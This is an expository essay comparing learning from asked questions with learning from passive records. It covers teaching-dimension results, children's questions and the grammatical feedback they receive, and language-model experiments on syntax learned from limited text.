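Goldman and Mathias (1993) prove a general version of this in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*. If a deterministic polynomial-time learner can identify every member of a class by asking questions about examples, then a writer with unlimited computing power can prepare a record from which a polynomial-time reader can learn. For L*, we can build such a record by running the algorithm on the target and writing down every string it asks about. Whenever it proposes a wrong machine, we add the shortest counterexample, choosing the alphabetically first if several tie.

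The reader also runs L*, looking up the answers in the record. To test a proposed machine, it searches the record for the first string the machine gets wrong. If there isn't one, the machine is correct, because otherwise the record would include a counterexample. Other correctly labelled strings in the record can't mislead the reader, since none of them can be an earlier counterexample.

Some kinds of description have no short characteristic samples. De la Higuera (1997) reports in *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference* that context-free grammars can't be identified from polynomial time and data. The same is true of nondeterministic automata, which can have several possible next states after the same symbol and can be much smaller than ordinary automata for the same language.

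### What the writer has to know

A short record can save Carl from asking, but its writer must already know where the cut-off is to tell him that 437,218 is in and 437,219 is out. A writer who doesn't know would have to list the labels of 999,999 positions to be sure of including the right pair, whereas Ben can find that pair with 20 adaptive questions.

The writer may also need to know what the reader assumes. Suppose 100 switches form 50 pairs, and the lamp is lit when both switches of at least one pair are on. If the reader knows that the rule consists of 50 groups of switches, a result by Goldman and Kearns shows that 150 examples are enough to identify the rule.

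If the reader doesn't know the number of groups, the record must include every setting with exactly one switch of each pair on, and there are 2⁵⁰ of these, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. In each one the lamp is dark, but it would be lit if those 50 switches formed a 51st group. No other setting can rule out that group, because turning on one more switch completes a pair and lights the lamp anyway. The teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of membership queries, so a learner that could ask only those would need at least as many. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that the teaching dimension is exponential for monotone formulas of polynomial size.

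*Teaching a black-box learner* is about a writer who knows the target but not the reader's concept class. One of its examples can be pictured as the medical records of 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, each of whom has taken 500 tests. Every sick patient has a reading of 1 on one test, a different test for each patient, and at least 2 on all the others. The healthy patients have the same readings with minus signs.

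A reader who uses only one test needs to see just the two patients with readings of 1 and −1 on it. If the record leaves out the sick one, the reader may set the cut-off at 1.5 and misclassify that patient. A writer who doesn't know which test the reader uses has to include all 1,000 patients.

A teacher can avoid this by quizzing the reader and choosing the next examples from the patients the reader gets wrong. The paper gives a method that needs at most about log |X| × log |H| times as many examples as the best record for that reader, where |X| is the number of items and |H| is the number of rules the reader might consider.

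The reader also has to recognise the right record. A library with one short record for each of Ann's million possible numbers would certainly contain the correct one, but it wouldn't help Carl unless he could find out which record was about Ann. Similarly, a program with a characteristic sample can handle extra examples about the right target, but examples about another target can ruin the result. If somebody mixes in strings from a machine that accepts an odd number of 1s, the combined list will label 11 both "yes" and "no". Ben doesn't have this problem because he knows whom he is asking.

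### Facts that no record contains

Sometimes no record exists because the fact is private. Suppose Emil sends Dora the message "meet me at the bank" in a town with a savings bank and a river bank. Other people's writing may show which meaning is more common, and Dora may remember that Emil likes fishing. But if nothing Emil has written depends on which bank he has in mind, existing text can't show which one he means. Dora can ask him, and his reply becomes a record that other people can read.

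Other facts are local and current, such as what is in this box now. A text can describe what such boxes usually contain or what was in this one last week, but it can't show what somebody put in it a minute ago. To find out, we have to open the box or ask someone who can see inside.

Achille and Soatto discuss a practical case of this, checking that a digital account belongs to the person trying to use it. They argue that a system relying on data it didn't choose will always lag behind attackers, because its owners have to keep adding new kinds of fakes to the data. A system that controls its own observations could instead ask the person to turn their head in a randomly chosen direction, which a prerecorded video may not show. They add that an outside user can't generally be certain the system has identified the person correctly, so the checking has to continue.

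Finally, a written record can determine some facts that nobody has ever asked about. Nobody has multiplied most pairs of 30-digit numbers, but anyone who learns the rules of multiplication from the record can work out the answers. The record doesn't determine the weight of a pebble that nobody has ever weighed, and asking helps only if the person asked can find the pebble and weigh it. Similarly, a reader can learn about other people's experiments from written reports, but only about the ones that somebody carried out.

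These kinds of facts overlap. Whether Emil is hungry is both private and current, and it's possible that nobody has asked him today.

### Listening to every answered question

Achille and Soatto observe that someone who passively hears the answer to every question in English, in lexicographic order, will eventually have the same information as a person playing twenty questions, though much later. The order has to put shorter questions first or limit their length. Otherwise the list would begin "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on forever, and the listener would never reach "b".

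If each question consists of 20 symbols with two possible values each, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible questions. At one answer per second, the whole list takes about 12 days. A player who needs 20 particular answers and can ask for them is finished in 20 seconds. A listener who can't choose waits 11.6 days on average for the last of the 20 if they are scattered randomly through the list, and nearly 44 days if the questions come at random with repetition.

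The wait depends on what the listener wants to know. If the questions are "is it at least 1?", "is it at least 2?" and so on, Carl will hear the first "no" at 437,219, after about five days, and can stop listening then.

Every additional symbol at least doubles the length of the list. If a question can have 40 characters, each a letter or a space, there are about 1.8 × 10⁵⁷ possible strings. At a billion answers a second, completing the list would take about 6 × 10⁴⁰ years. Leaving out the gibberish would shorten the list enormously, but the number of sensible questions also grows exponentially with their length.

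Achille and Soatto note another advantage of choosing the observations, which is that an active learner can monitor whether it is still getting the variety it needs, while a passive one can only wait to see whether the missing cases turn up. The listener also depends on somebody being able to answer every question correctly, including the ones about Emil's intentions and the unweighed pebble. And an answer about what is in the box now may be out of date if it arrives 12 days later, because somebody may have emptied the box in the meantime.

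## What children ask and what answers they get

A small child spends much of the day in Carl's position, overhearing talk about other things, but can also ask questions, which Carl cannot. To count as a learner with queries, a child has to choose what to ask and get an answer that bears on what the child is trying to learn. Children's questions about the world often fit this description, but what they do to learn grammar fits it much less well.

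### How often children ask, and whether they want the answer

The best-known count is in Chouinard's *Children's questions* (2007), which analyses recordings of four children talking with adults at home at various ages from 14 months to five years. ASCD's *What Children Learn from Questioning* (2015), an article for teachers, reports more than 200 hours of recordings containing about 25,000 questions. *Why Is Toma Late to School Again?* (Ruggeri, Sim and Xu, 2017) gives the average as 107 questions an hour. *What makes this a wug?* reports that about 76 of these sought information. The others included requests for help or permission, such as "Can I go outside?"

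Four children are a small sample, and the rate covers only the time they spent talking with an adult. Other children ask fewer questions. Gauvain, Munroe and Beebe (2013), in *Children's Questions in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, describe a British study in which young girls averaged 26 questions an hour at home.

Until about age two and a half, the children in Chouinard's recordings mostly asked for simple facts, such as what something was called or where it was. By age three, about a quarter of their information-seeking questions asked for explanations. ASCD cites an analysis by Frazier, Gelman and Wellman in which adults gave informative replies to only about a third of such questions.

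The children's reactions suggest that they wanted information, not just attention. They often agreed or asked a follow-up question after a satisfactory answer, but were more likely to repeat the question or suggest their own explanation after an unsatisfactory one. Ronfard, Zambrana and colleagues (2018), in *Question-asking in childhood*, report this persistence from 18 months. They add that infants and toddlers almost never repeat an unanswered statement, although a child who only wanted attention would have as much reason to repeat a statement as a question.

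Children also partly consider who is likely to know. Ronfard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 16-month-olds pointed at unfamiliar objects more often when the adult with them had named familiar objects correctly than when the adult had misnamed them. In another experiment, 20-month-olds had to find a toy. Half of them had learned that they could look at a parent for help, and these infants did so more often when they hadn't seen where the toy went. The untrained infants looked at their parents equally often whether or not they had seen, so knowing when to ask seems to be partly learned.

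By the age of four, children can use questions to solve a problem. Chouinard asked 67 four-year-olds to work out which of two things was in a closed box, and let half of them ask questions first. The children who could ask questions were significantly more likely to get it right. Their questions included "does it purr?", which is effectively a membership query.

### How efficient the questions are

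A good questioner would try to split the remaining possibilities about evenly, as Ben does. Ruggeri, Lombrozo and colleagues (2016), in *Sources of Developmental Change in the Efficiency of Information Search*, tested this with a version of Twenty Questions. Players saw 16 pictures, for example eight animals and eight plants. The animals were four fish and four birds, and the birds were two owls and two parrots. The players had to find out which kind lived on a distant planet. The answer could be any of 14 groups: the two large ones, the four middle ones or the eight small ones.

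The experimenter could reply "yes", "no" or "some". If a player asks about animals, "yes" leaves one possibility, "no" leaves seven and "some" leaves six. The average information in the reply is therefore

(1/14) log₂ 14 + (7/14) log₂ (14/7) + (6/14) log₂ (14/6) ≈ 1.3 bits,

where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both replies are equally likely. A question about parrots leaves three possibilities after "yes" and 11 after "no", which gives only 0.75 bits. Over three rounds, adults opened with one of the large groups 1.87 times on average, ten-year-olds 1.13 times and seven-year-olds 0.41 times.

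In a second experiment, players could ask only about single pictures. The table shows the average number of questions before the right answer.

| Player | Any category or picture | Single pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible strategy | 2.85 | 4.17 |
| Adults | 3.36 | 4.11 |
| Ten-year-olds | 4.38 | 5.96 |
| Seven-year-olds | 4.92 | 7.79 |

In the first experiment, the players' questions gained 0.83 bits on average. Random questions in the same positions would have gained 0.50 bits, and the best ones 1.06. Part of the loss came from players who kept asking after only one possibility was left, when there was no more information to gain. Among the seven-year-olds, 83% did this in at least one round, as did 52% of the adults.

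Younger children do this even more. Chai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Preschoolers' information search strategies*, gave children aged four to six the version with single pictures and let them point. The children needed 10.75 questions on average, while a computer program that chose pictures at random needed only 7.44. But the program stopped as soon as one possibility remained, whereas the children had to notice this themselves. They had reached that point after 6.28 questions, sooner than the program. About 62% of all their questions ruled nothing out. Chai and colleagues suggest that such caution may be useful. Checking again could be sensible for a child who isn't sure of having understood an answer, as it is for a learner whose teacher sometimes makes mistakes.

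Thinking of a good question seems to be harder than recognising one. In the 2017 experiments, five-year-olds heard about a monster called Toma who was often late for school, and said which of two friends would find out why first. In one version, Toma had been late for six different reasons on six days, and three of them involved losing something. Asking "Were you late because you could not find something?" would provide one bit of information on average, compared with about 0.65 for "Was your bike broken?" In another version, Toma had overslept on five days out of eight, so asking about that single reason was better. The children took this difference into account.

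Children also ask better questions when they get help with categories. In *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* (Ruggeri, Walker and colleagues, 2021), 125 children aged four to six had to find out which kind of monster made a machine play music. Without help, 78% of their questions were about one of the smallest groups. This fell to 62% when the experimenter mentioned beforehand the patterns, shapes and colours that distinguished the monsters. From about age seven, children adjust their questions without such help. In *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search* (Ruggeri and Lombrozo, 2015), they asked more questions about groups of explanations when the explanations were equally likely.

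### Does anyone tell children what is ungrammatical?

Children rarely ask whether a sentence is grammatical. If they get the negative evidence that learners in Gold's theorem lack, it must come mainly from how adults react to what the children say.

In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied recordings of three American children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, and compared what the parents said after grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The parents' approval or disapproval depended on whether what the child said was true. Eve's mother agreed when Eve said, ungrammatically, that her mother was a girl, while Adam's mother corrected him when he used a grammatical sentence but named the wrong day for a television programme. Brown and Hanlon also found no clear difference in how often grammatical and ungrammatical sentences caused misunderstandings.

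Later researchers looked for subtler reactions. In 1984, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, Rebecca Treiman and Maita Schneiderman studied 40 mothers and their children, aged two to five. The mothers of the two-year-olds repeated about 21% of their children's ungrammatical sentences, often with corrections, but only 12% of the grammatical ones. The researchers found no such difference for the older children.

This is very weak evidence about any one sentence. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that a sentence is wrong, and the mother repeats it. The chance rises to

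0.208 / (0.208 + 0.12) ≈ 63%.

If she doesn't repeat it, the chance falls to 47%. Her reaction supplies about 0.01 bits on average, compared with one bit from a reliable answer to a membership query. The child would have to say the sentence about 370 times to keep the risk of a wrong conclusion below 1% either way.

In 1993, Gary Marcus reviewed the studies of parents' reactions to children's grammatical errors and calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word more than 85 times to be reasonably certain whether it was grammatical. He also noted that the studies had found no kind of feedback that was given to all children, at all ages and for all types of error. Since all children learn to avoid such errors, he concluded that they must have some internal way of getting rid of them.

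Adults often check what a child means by saying it in the usual way. If a child says "he falled", a parent may ask "he fell down?" The two sentences have the same intended meaning but different forms, so the child can infer that the adult's form is right. In 2003, Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark argued that earlier studies should have looked for these reformulations instead. They searched for them in recordings of five children between two and four, three learning English and two French. When the children were two, adults reformulated roughly half to two-thirds of their errors. Adults did so at similar rates for errors in pronunciation, word endings, word choice and sentence structure, and significantly more often than they repeated correct sentences.

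The children seemed to notice the adults' reformulations. They sometimes repeated the corrected part or said "yeah" before going on, and they objected when an adult had misunderstood them. These responses don't show that the reformulations changed the children's grammar.

An experiment by Matthew Saxton in 1997 gives more direct evidence of learning. He taught five-year-olds invented verbs with irregular past tenses. Children who heard the irregular form right after making a mistake later used it more often than children who had heard it only in ordinary sentences. But James Morgan, Katherine Bonamo and Lisa Travis reported in 1995 that, in the recordings of Adam, Eve and Sarah, the children did not make fewer errors after hearing more corrected repetitions. So a correction can help a child learn a new verb in an experiment, but whether children depend on them at home remains open.

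### How far a reformulation resembles an answered query

A child who says "he falled" has chosen an item, and the adult's reply depends on whether that item belongs to the language. The reformulation "he fell" has one advantage over a plain "no" to a membership query, because it shows which part of the sentence was wrong. It therefore resembles the answer to one of Mousawi and colleagues' contrastive queries.

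This extra detail weakens Marcus's calculation, because the child doesn't have to repeat the same sentence. If "falled" turns up in 20 different sentences, the child can combine all the corrections of that word. More frequent feedback would also help. If adults rephrase 60% of wrong forms and, by assumption, 20% of right ones, each reaction supplies about 0.12 bits, and the child needs about 30 reactions instead of 370 to keep the risk of error below 1%.

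A child's error differs from a question in other ways too. A child who says "he falled" usually wants to tell someone about a fall, and isn't testing a verb. If the adult carries on with the conversation, the child can't conclude that the verb was right, because adults let many errors pass. The child also can't treat every rephrasing as a correction, because adults rephrase correct sentences too, for instance to add a detail, and change "I" to "you" as a normal part of replying.

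Children also mostly say things that their current grammar allows, so they won't discover a construction that it wrongly rules out unless they hear someone else use it. But this habit suits Gold's problem, because a child whose grammar allows too much will sooner or later say some of the sentences it wrongly allows. In this respect, a talking child is more like Angluin's learner that tests its hypothesis on examples and waits for a counterexample.

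The child also has to take in the correction. Pearl distinguishes the speech a child hears from the part the child learns from. In one of her examples, a mother asks "Why did you think it was a good idea to draw on the wall?" and the child, distracted by the mention of drawing, thinks she is asking why the child drew on the wall. A child who misunderstands a sentence like this may learn something false from grammatical input.

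### Live speakers, recordings and video chat

If children learn more from a conversation than from a recording of the same sentences, the recording may have lacked something they needed, or they may have made less use of what it contained.

Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu tested this with nine-month-old American infants in 2003. Over about four weeks, one group had 12 sessions of 25 minutes with Mandarin speakers, who read to the infants and played with them. A control group had similar sessions in English. The infants then took a test on two Mandarin consonants that English doesn't distinguish. Those who had met the Mandarin speakers scored about 66%, against 57% for the English group. Other infants who saw or heard recordings of the Mandarin speakers for the same length of time did no better than the English group.

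The live speakers looked at the infants and responded to them, which may have kept the infants' attention or shown them what the speech was about. The recordings also contained the two consonants, and nine-month-olds can't ask which sounds Mandarin distinguishes, so neither missing sounds nor questions can explain the difference between the groups.

In 2014, Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff separated the effect of responsiveness from that of physical presence by teaching invented verbs to 36 children aged 24 to 30 months. A third of the children met the experimenter in person, a third talked to her by video chat, and a third watched a recording of her video chat with another child, so her speech and pauses were not timed to the child watching. The children learned the verbs in person and by video chat, but not from the recording.

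This is good evidence that timing matters, but we can learn little from it about the value of choosing a question, because the experimenter chose the verbs in advance and tried to teach all three groups the same ones. Georgene Troseth and colleagues also found in 2018 that toddlers could fail to learn an object's name even from someone who responded to them by video.

To measure the value of choice, researchers would have to let one child decide what to ask about and give the same answers to a second child who is paying equal attention. Studies of pointing come closer to this comparison. Ronfard and colleagues report that 18-month-olds, but not 12-month-olds, remembered the names of new objects better when they heard the names in response to pointing. But infants point at things that interest them, and that interest may be why they remember the names better.

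In 2018, Sarah Roseberry Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl let nine-month-olds start short Mandarin videos by touching a screen, either alone or with another infant. Only the infants with a partner showed signs of learning the Mandarin sounds in their brain responses. Being able to start a video was therefore not enough, though choosing when to hear more speech is much less specific than choosing a question.

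Conversation can also help when the child asks no questions. Nautilus describes research in which a computer program read a story to children aged three to six and asked them questions about it. These children understood the story as well as children who discussed it with a parent, and better than children who only listened. The article also describes an experiment in which an adult looked into a bucket and said "It's a modi!" while toddlers were playing with another toy. The toddlers usually followed the adult's gaze and later connected the word with the object in the bucket. They had asked nothing, but unlike the octopus on its cable, they could see what the speaker meant.

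### Children whom adults seldom address

Children seem able to learn to talk without getting many answers to their questions, or even much conversation. In some communities, children normally get little of either. In 2020, Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson reported on day-long recordings they had made of ten children under about three in a Tseltal Mayan village in southern Mexico. People spoke directly to these children for less than four minutes an hour on average, but the children began to babble, say words and combine them at about the same ages as children elsewhere.

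Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues found even less speech to children among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia. In a 2019 study based on short observations at many times of day, they estimated that people spent less than a minute per daylight hour talking one-to-one to children under four. Later work with audio recordings showed that such estimates depend on the method and on what counts as a child's input, for example whether researchers include speech to a group.

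Overheard speech could make up for some of this. In 2024, Ruthe Foushee and Mahesh Srinivasan tested Tseltal infants, whose mothers carry them on their backs through much of the day's conversation. The infants looked towards the right pictures when they heard common nouns, as American infants do. They also understood respectful forms of address that people in the village use only to greet adults, so they must have learned these words by overhearing them.

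Direct speech may still make a difference. In a 2012 study in a Yucatec Mayan village, Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow found that the range of words adults addressed to two-year-olds predicted the children's vocabulary about a year later, while overheard speech did not. In 2023, Elika Bergelson and colleagues analysed recordings of 1,001 children from six continents and found that children who heard more adult talk also vocalised more. Cause could run either way in these correlations, since talkative children may draw more speech from adults. A child can also reach the usual milestones on time while knowing fewer words.

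What children ask, and whom they ask, also varies between cultures. Gauvain and colleagues used observations from 1978 and 1979 of 96 children aged three and five in Belize, Kenya, Nepal and American Samoa. Information-seeking questions made up 10.0% of what these children said, against 13.3% for Chouinard's four American children. But only 4.5% of the 96 children's questions were requests for an explanation, compared with about 24% in the American sample. The 96 children put only 27% of their questions to a parent, and most of the rest to other children.

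The first comparison is rough because it includes only four American children. The observers also recorded just one action at a time, so we can't calculate how many questions these children asked per hour. But the gap in requests for explanations is too large to dismiss for these reasons. Gauvain and colleagues suggest that "why?" may seem disrespectful where children are expected to obey their elders, and that children who help with adult work can see for themselves how things are done. Asking adults for explanations is therefore one way to learn about the world, but many children learn while rarely asking for them.

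Corrections of grammar vary in the same way. Elinor Ochs reported in 1982 that adults in a Samoan village rarely reworded what small children said, because they expected children to make themselves understood. Samoan children still learn Samoan grammar, which supports Marcus's view that reformulations aren't necessary, though they may speed up learning where adults provide them.

### An information budget

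We can roughly compare how much information children get from answers and from the speech around them. Suppose a child talks with an attentive adult for an hour every day and gets an informative answer to every question. At 76 information-seeking questions an hour, the child gets 27,740 answers a year. At the British rate of 26 questions of any kind an hour, the child gets 9,490.

How much information an answer gives depends on the question. In the planet game, answers averaged 0.83 bits, though those players were seven or older. An answer to "what's that?" can give much more. If a child considers 1,000 names equally likely, hearing the right one gives about 10 bits.

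Betty Hart and Todd Risley's 1995 study of American families implies that a child hears about 3 to 11 million words a year, depending on the family. The table uses 6 million. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries about one bit per letter, so five bits per word is a reasonable round figure.

| Source | Items per year | Bits per item | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, 26 an hour | 9,490 | 0.83 | about 7,900 |
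| Answers, 76 an hour | 27,740 | 0.83 | about 23,000 |
| Answers with a new name, 76 an hour | 27,740 | 10 | about 277,000 |
| Words heard | 6,000,000 | 5 | 30,000,000 |

Even if we generously assume that every answer is a new name, answers supply less than 1% as much information as the words a child hears. A child who talked with adults for four hours a day at the same rate would still get less than 4% as much from answers.

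But most of the information in overheard speech is about things the child doesn't need to know, such as which of two cousins is coming on Thursday. Ann's remarks to her friend might contain millions of bits without revealing her number. To match 23,000 bits of answers, 6 million overheard words would have to supply one useful bit every 260 words on the subjects the child asks about. They may never include the name of an animal in front of the child, though almost every sentence is relevant to learning the grammar of ordinary sentences.

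Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, nearly all of it about words and their meanings. That is about 1,900 bits a day over 18 years. Seventy-six answers a day would supply only 63 of these bits if each answer were worth 0.83 bits, but 760 if each taught the child a new name. So questions could account for a good part of a child's vocabulary, but only if the child used most of them to ask about new words and remembered the answers. Chouinard's recordings show that children ask about many other things.

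Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that syntax requires only about 700 bits of information. If a child says 100 sentences a day that it isn't sure about, adults would supply 700 bits in about two months at 0.12 bits per reaction, or in nearly two years at 0.01 bits. Both times are underestimates, because a tenth correction of "falled" adds much less than the first, and many reactions would concern individual words rather than syntax. Even so, weak negative evidence can add up over a childhood, even when it can't settle whether a particular sentence is grammatical.

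## What language models learn from text and from asking

Researchers could not raise a child on speech that never responds to anything the child says, but they can come close to those conditions with a language model. They control every sentence of its training text, and during ordinary training nobody corrects the model or answers its questions.

### The gap in words

Toddlers start to produce recognisable sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words, according to Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, takes this estimate from an MIT Technology Review article of August 24, 2026. Frank adds that GPT-2, a 2019 model, becomes a "nonsense generator" when trained on only 30 million words.

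In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2026) use a figure of 2 to 7 million words a year for English-speaking children. The table compares these numbers with the amount of text used to train three language models.

| Learner | Words received |
|---|---|
| Toddler starting to produce sentences | 10–30 million |
| English-speaking child by age 13 | 26–91 million |
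| GPT-2 (2019) | about 8 billion |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 200 billion |
| Qwen3 (2025) | about 25 trillion |

Companies measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI reported 300 billion for GPT-3, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages. The table assumes 0.7 words per token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these counts for their leading models.

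Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* reports that a human who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. A person who hears 2 to 7 million words a year would hear 180 to 640 billion words in that time, which is about the scale of GPT-3's training data. At the same rate, hearing as many words as Qwen3 was trained on would take 3.6 to 12.6 million years.

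Most of this extra text does little for grammar. Leong and Linzen trained five models with GPT-2's design on 100 million words each and tested them on BLiMP, a large set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability 76.7% of the time. The original GPT-2 did only slightly better with 80 times as much text. The larger collections mainly add knowledge of the world and the ability to write about it, including skills that toddlers also lack, such as summarising a chemistry paper.

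*Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, presents a 2025 theory of how children build up language. Lancaster University, whose researchers took part in the work, describes the process as active and ever-changing. The theory may well be right, but the gap between how many words children and language models learn from can't confirm it, because children also differ from models in their brains, senses and social contact, as well as in being able to ask questions.

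Some evidence suggests that a passive learner can get further on a child's input than Frank's remark about GPT-2 implies. Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, reports that a neural network trained on a thousand days of audio recordings from infants' surroundings built its vocabulary at about the same pace as real children. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова*, describes a network that was given two years of childlike experience but learned no words until it could revisit earlier material. Replaying old recordings adds no information, so they already contained what the network needed, and the obstacle was how it processed them.

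### Rules that children's input rarely illustrates

Linguists have long argued that children must be born with something that guides them to the right grammatical rules, because they master some rules that the speech around them hardly ever illustrates. This is the "poverty of the stimulus" argument. Language models have no built-in grammar, so researchers can use them to test part of it.

In 2025, Xiulin Yang's *Do Neural Language Models Learn Like Children?* introduced a test called PoSH-Bench. Models are trained on collections of 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words. In the collections of up to 50 million words, about three quarters of the words are speech, including talk to children, adult conversation and film subtitles, and the rest is simple writing. The models are then tested on pairs of sentences, one that follows a rule and one that breaks it, so guessing would be right half the time.

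| Rule | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes–no questions | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? | 59% | 59% |
| What "one" can replace | She ate a slice of cake and he ate another one. | She ate a slice of cake and he ate another one of cake. | 47% | 57% |
| Whom "herself" refers to | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 56% | 72% |
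| Islands | What did she think that he likes? | What did she wonder whether he likes? | 70% | 79% |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna go? | Who do you wanna go? | 64% | 90% |

The first rule has been at the centre of the debate for decades. To turn "the man who the boy did see will leave" into a question, a speaker has to move "will", which belongs to the main clause, rather than "did", which comes first. Sentences that show the difference make up less than 0.2% of speech to children, but children follow the rule by about age five. The models do only a little better than chance, and training them on ten times as much text doesn't help.

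Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't come from, such as a clause beginning with "whether". Learning them seems to require negative evidence, because a learner has to find out that something is forbidden. The models nevertheless score 70% after training on 10 million words without corrections. This score may overstate what they learned, because "think that" is more common than "wonder whether", so a model could prefer the right sentence without knowing the rule. Yang also cites a 2025 study in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two of the three kinds of island in PoSH-Bench. The "wanna" pair has a similar weakness, because "when" goes more naturally with "go" than "who" does.

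To test whether the models relied on the few direct examples in their training text, Yang trained others on text without those examples. For yes–no questions, Yang removed the questions that show which auxiliary moves. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), which presents PoSH-Bench under a new title, explains that the two versions of the text have equal numbers of sentences, so a difference between the models couldn't come from the amount of text. Yang found no reliable difference overall, which means the models learned whatever they knew about these rules mostly from sentences that illustrate them indirectly.

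The kind of training text mattered more for some rules. Models trained on Wikipedia instead of mostly speech chose the right use of "one" only 26% to 36% of the time, far below chance, but did slightly better on yes–no questions.

Yang also tried to make the models learn more like children. One group was first trained on nested brackets, which have a layered structure like sentences. Another started with a short effective memory that grew during training, following the idea that children benefit from remembering less. Both changes improved scores on general grammar tests but not on PoSH-Bench. At 100 million words, about twice Yang's estimate of a six-year-old's input, the average score is still only about 70%, while six-year-olds are close to adults on several of these rules. The text plainly contains some of the evidence a learner needs, but we can't tell from these results whether the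 rest is missing or whether this kind of model fails to use it.

### Verbs that resist the passive

English speakers can turn most sentences with an object into the passive, but "one hour was lasted by the meeting" sounds wrong. Never having heard this sentence can't fully explain why, because most people have probably never heard "the editor was defenestrated by the writer" either, and they accept it. The restriction can't simply be innate, because it varies between languages. Leong and Linzen note that Kinyarwanda speakers can say that two buttons "are had by" a shirt.

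Leong and Linzen asked 60 English speakers to rate how acceptable active and passive sentences were, from 0 to 100. For ordinary verbs such as "push" and "drop", the passive scored about 9 points lower than the active. For "last", "take" and "require" with lengths of time, it scored 62 points lower on average. Leong and Linzen then calculated how much less probable each passive sentence was than the active one under their language models, which were trained on 100 million words. Across the 28 verbs, the models' differences correlated with the human ones at 0.91. For a much simpler model, which predicted each word from the two before it, the correlation was 0.68.

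The agreement was weaker on an older set of 475 verbs, with a correlation of 0.42. People's judgements of the sentences with those verbs were also less consistent. Since all the ordinary verbs in the first set were common, the experiment didn't test whether the models would accept a rare verb such as "defenestrated".

Next, Leong and Linzen changed the training text to find out where the models got their evidence. In the original text, "drop" appeared in 3,279 active sentences and 1,146 passive ones, while "last" appeared in 723 active sentences and only four passive ones. They deleted all but 18 of the passive sentences with "drop", so that the proportion of passives was the same for both verbs. Models trained on this version found the passive of "drop" less acceptable than before. The same happened with all 12 pairs of verbs they tried.

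So the models treat the absence of a form as evidence against it, as Horning's learner could with random samples. But "drop" still didn't become as bad in the passive as "last", so frequency was only part of the evidence. Further experiments, which changed the contexts in which a verb appeared and added an invented verb to the text, showed that meaning contributes independently of frequency. A verb is less acceptable in the passive if the event it describes doesn't affect its object, as a meeting doesn't affect the hour it lasts.

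This is strong evidence that a learner can pick up many exceptions of this kind without correction. The models were trained on about as much language as an English speaker has heard by adolescence, but it came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, which are hardly typical of what children hear. Models of this size have not shown the same success with yes–no questions and "one". Children may learn these rules with the help of something innate, or from what they see and do while people talk. Correction is not an obvious explanation, since adults correct so few of the relevant sentences.

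### Giving a small model a teacher

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train the best model they can on at most 100 million words. The organisers of the 2025 round reported that new model designs and training methods tended to give the best results, and that some entries beat the best methods of earlier years. When a new method learns more from the same number of words, the older methods must have failed to use some of the evidence.

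The 2025 round also had an interaction track, where a small student model could learn from a larger teacher. The student could receive at most 100 million words in total, including everything the teacher wrote, and it couldn't see the teacher's internal calculations. In one entry, by Jonas Mayer Martins and colleagues, the student wrote stories and the teacher rated them for readability, coherence and creativity. One million words of this training improved the student's storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary next-word prediction.

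The comparison is impressive, but the word limit applies only to the student. The teacher had learned what a coherent story looks like from far more text than any child hears, and each rating passed some of that knowledge to the student. The student also didn't have to ask for specific information. It wrote a story and received a rating, much as a child says a sentence and sees how adults react.

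In 2024, Ziqiao Ma, Zekun Wang and Joyce Chai tested a closer imitation of parents. Their student model tried to continue a sentence, and a teacher model then demonstrated a better continuation. The student learned words faster this way than from ordinary training. Both the demonstrations and the feedback on the student's own attempts contributed to the gain.

### Students that ask about an unfamiliar document

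In *INTERACT*, Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues (2024) let language models ask questions in ordinary English. They collected 1,347 song lyrics, news articles, film plots, academic papers and images. The texts dated from after the models' training. A teacher model could see each item, and a student model could only ask about it. After each answer, the student took a nine-question quiz. The researchers had removed quiz questions that a model could answer without the item.

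The table gives the average scores on the four kinds of text when the student was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| What the model had | Quiz score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the document | 48% |
| Answers to five of its own questions | 74% |
| A written lesson | 79% |
| The lesson and answers to five questions | 81% |
| The document itself | 90% |

The rise from 48% to 74% shows that the student could ask sensible questions, but most of it came from getting information about a document it had never seen. A lesson the student had no part in choosing worked better than five questions. The lesson's writer had read the document and could pick out what mattered, while the student had to guess what might be in it. A stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote the lessons, which may explain some of the difference.

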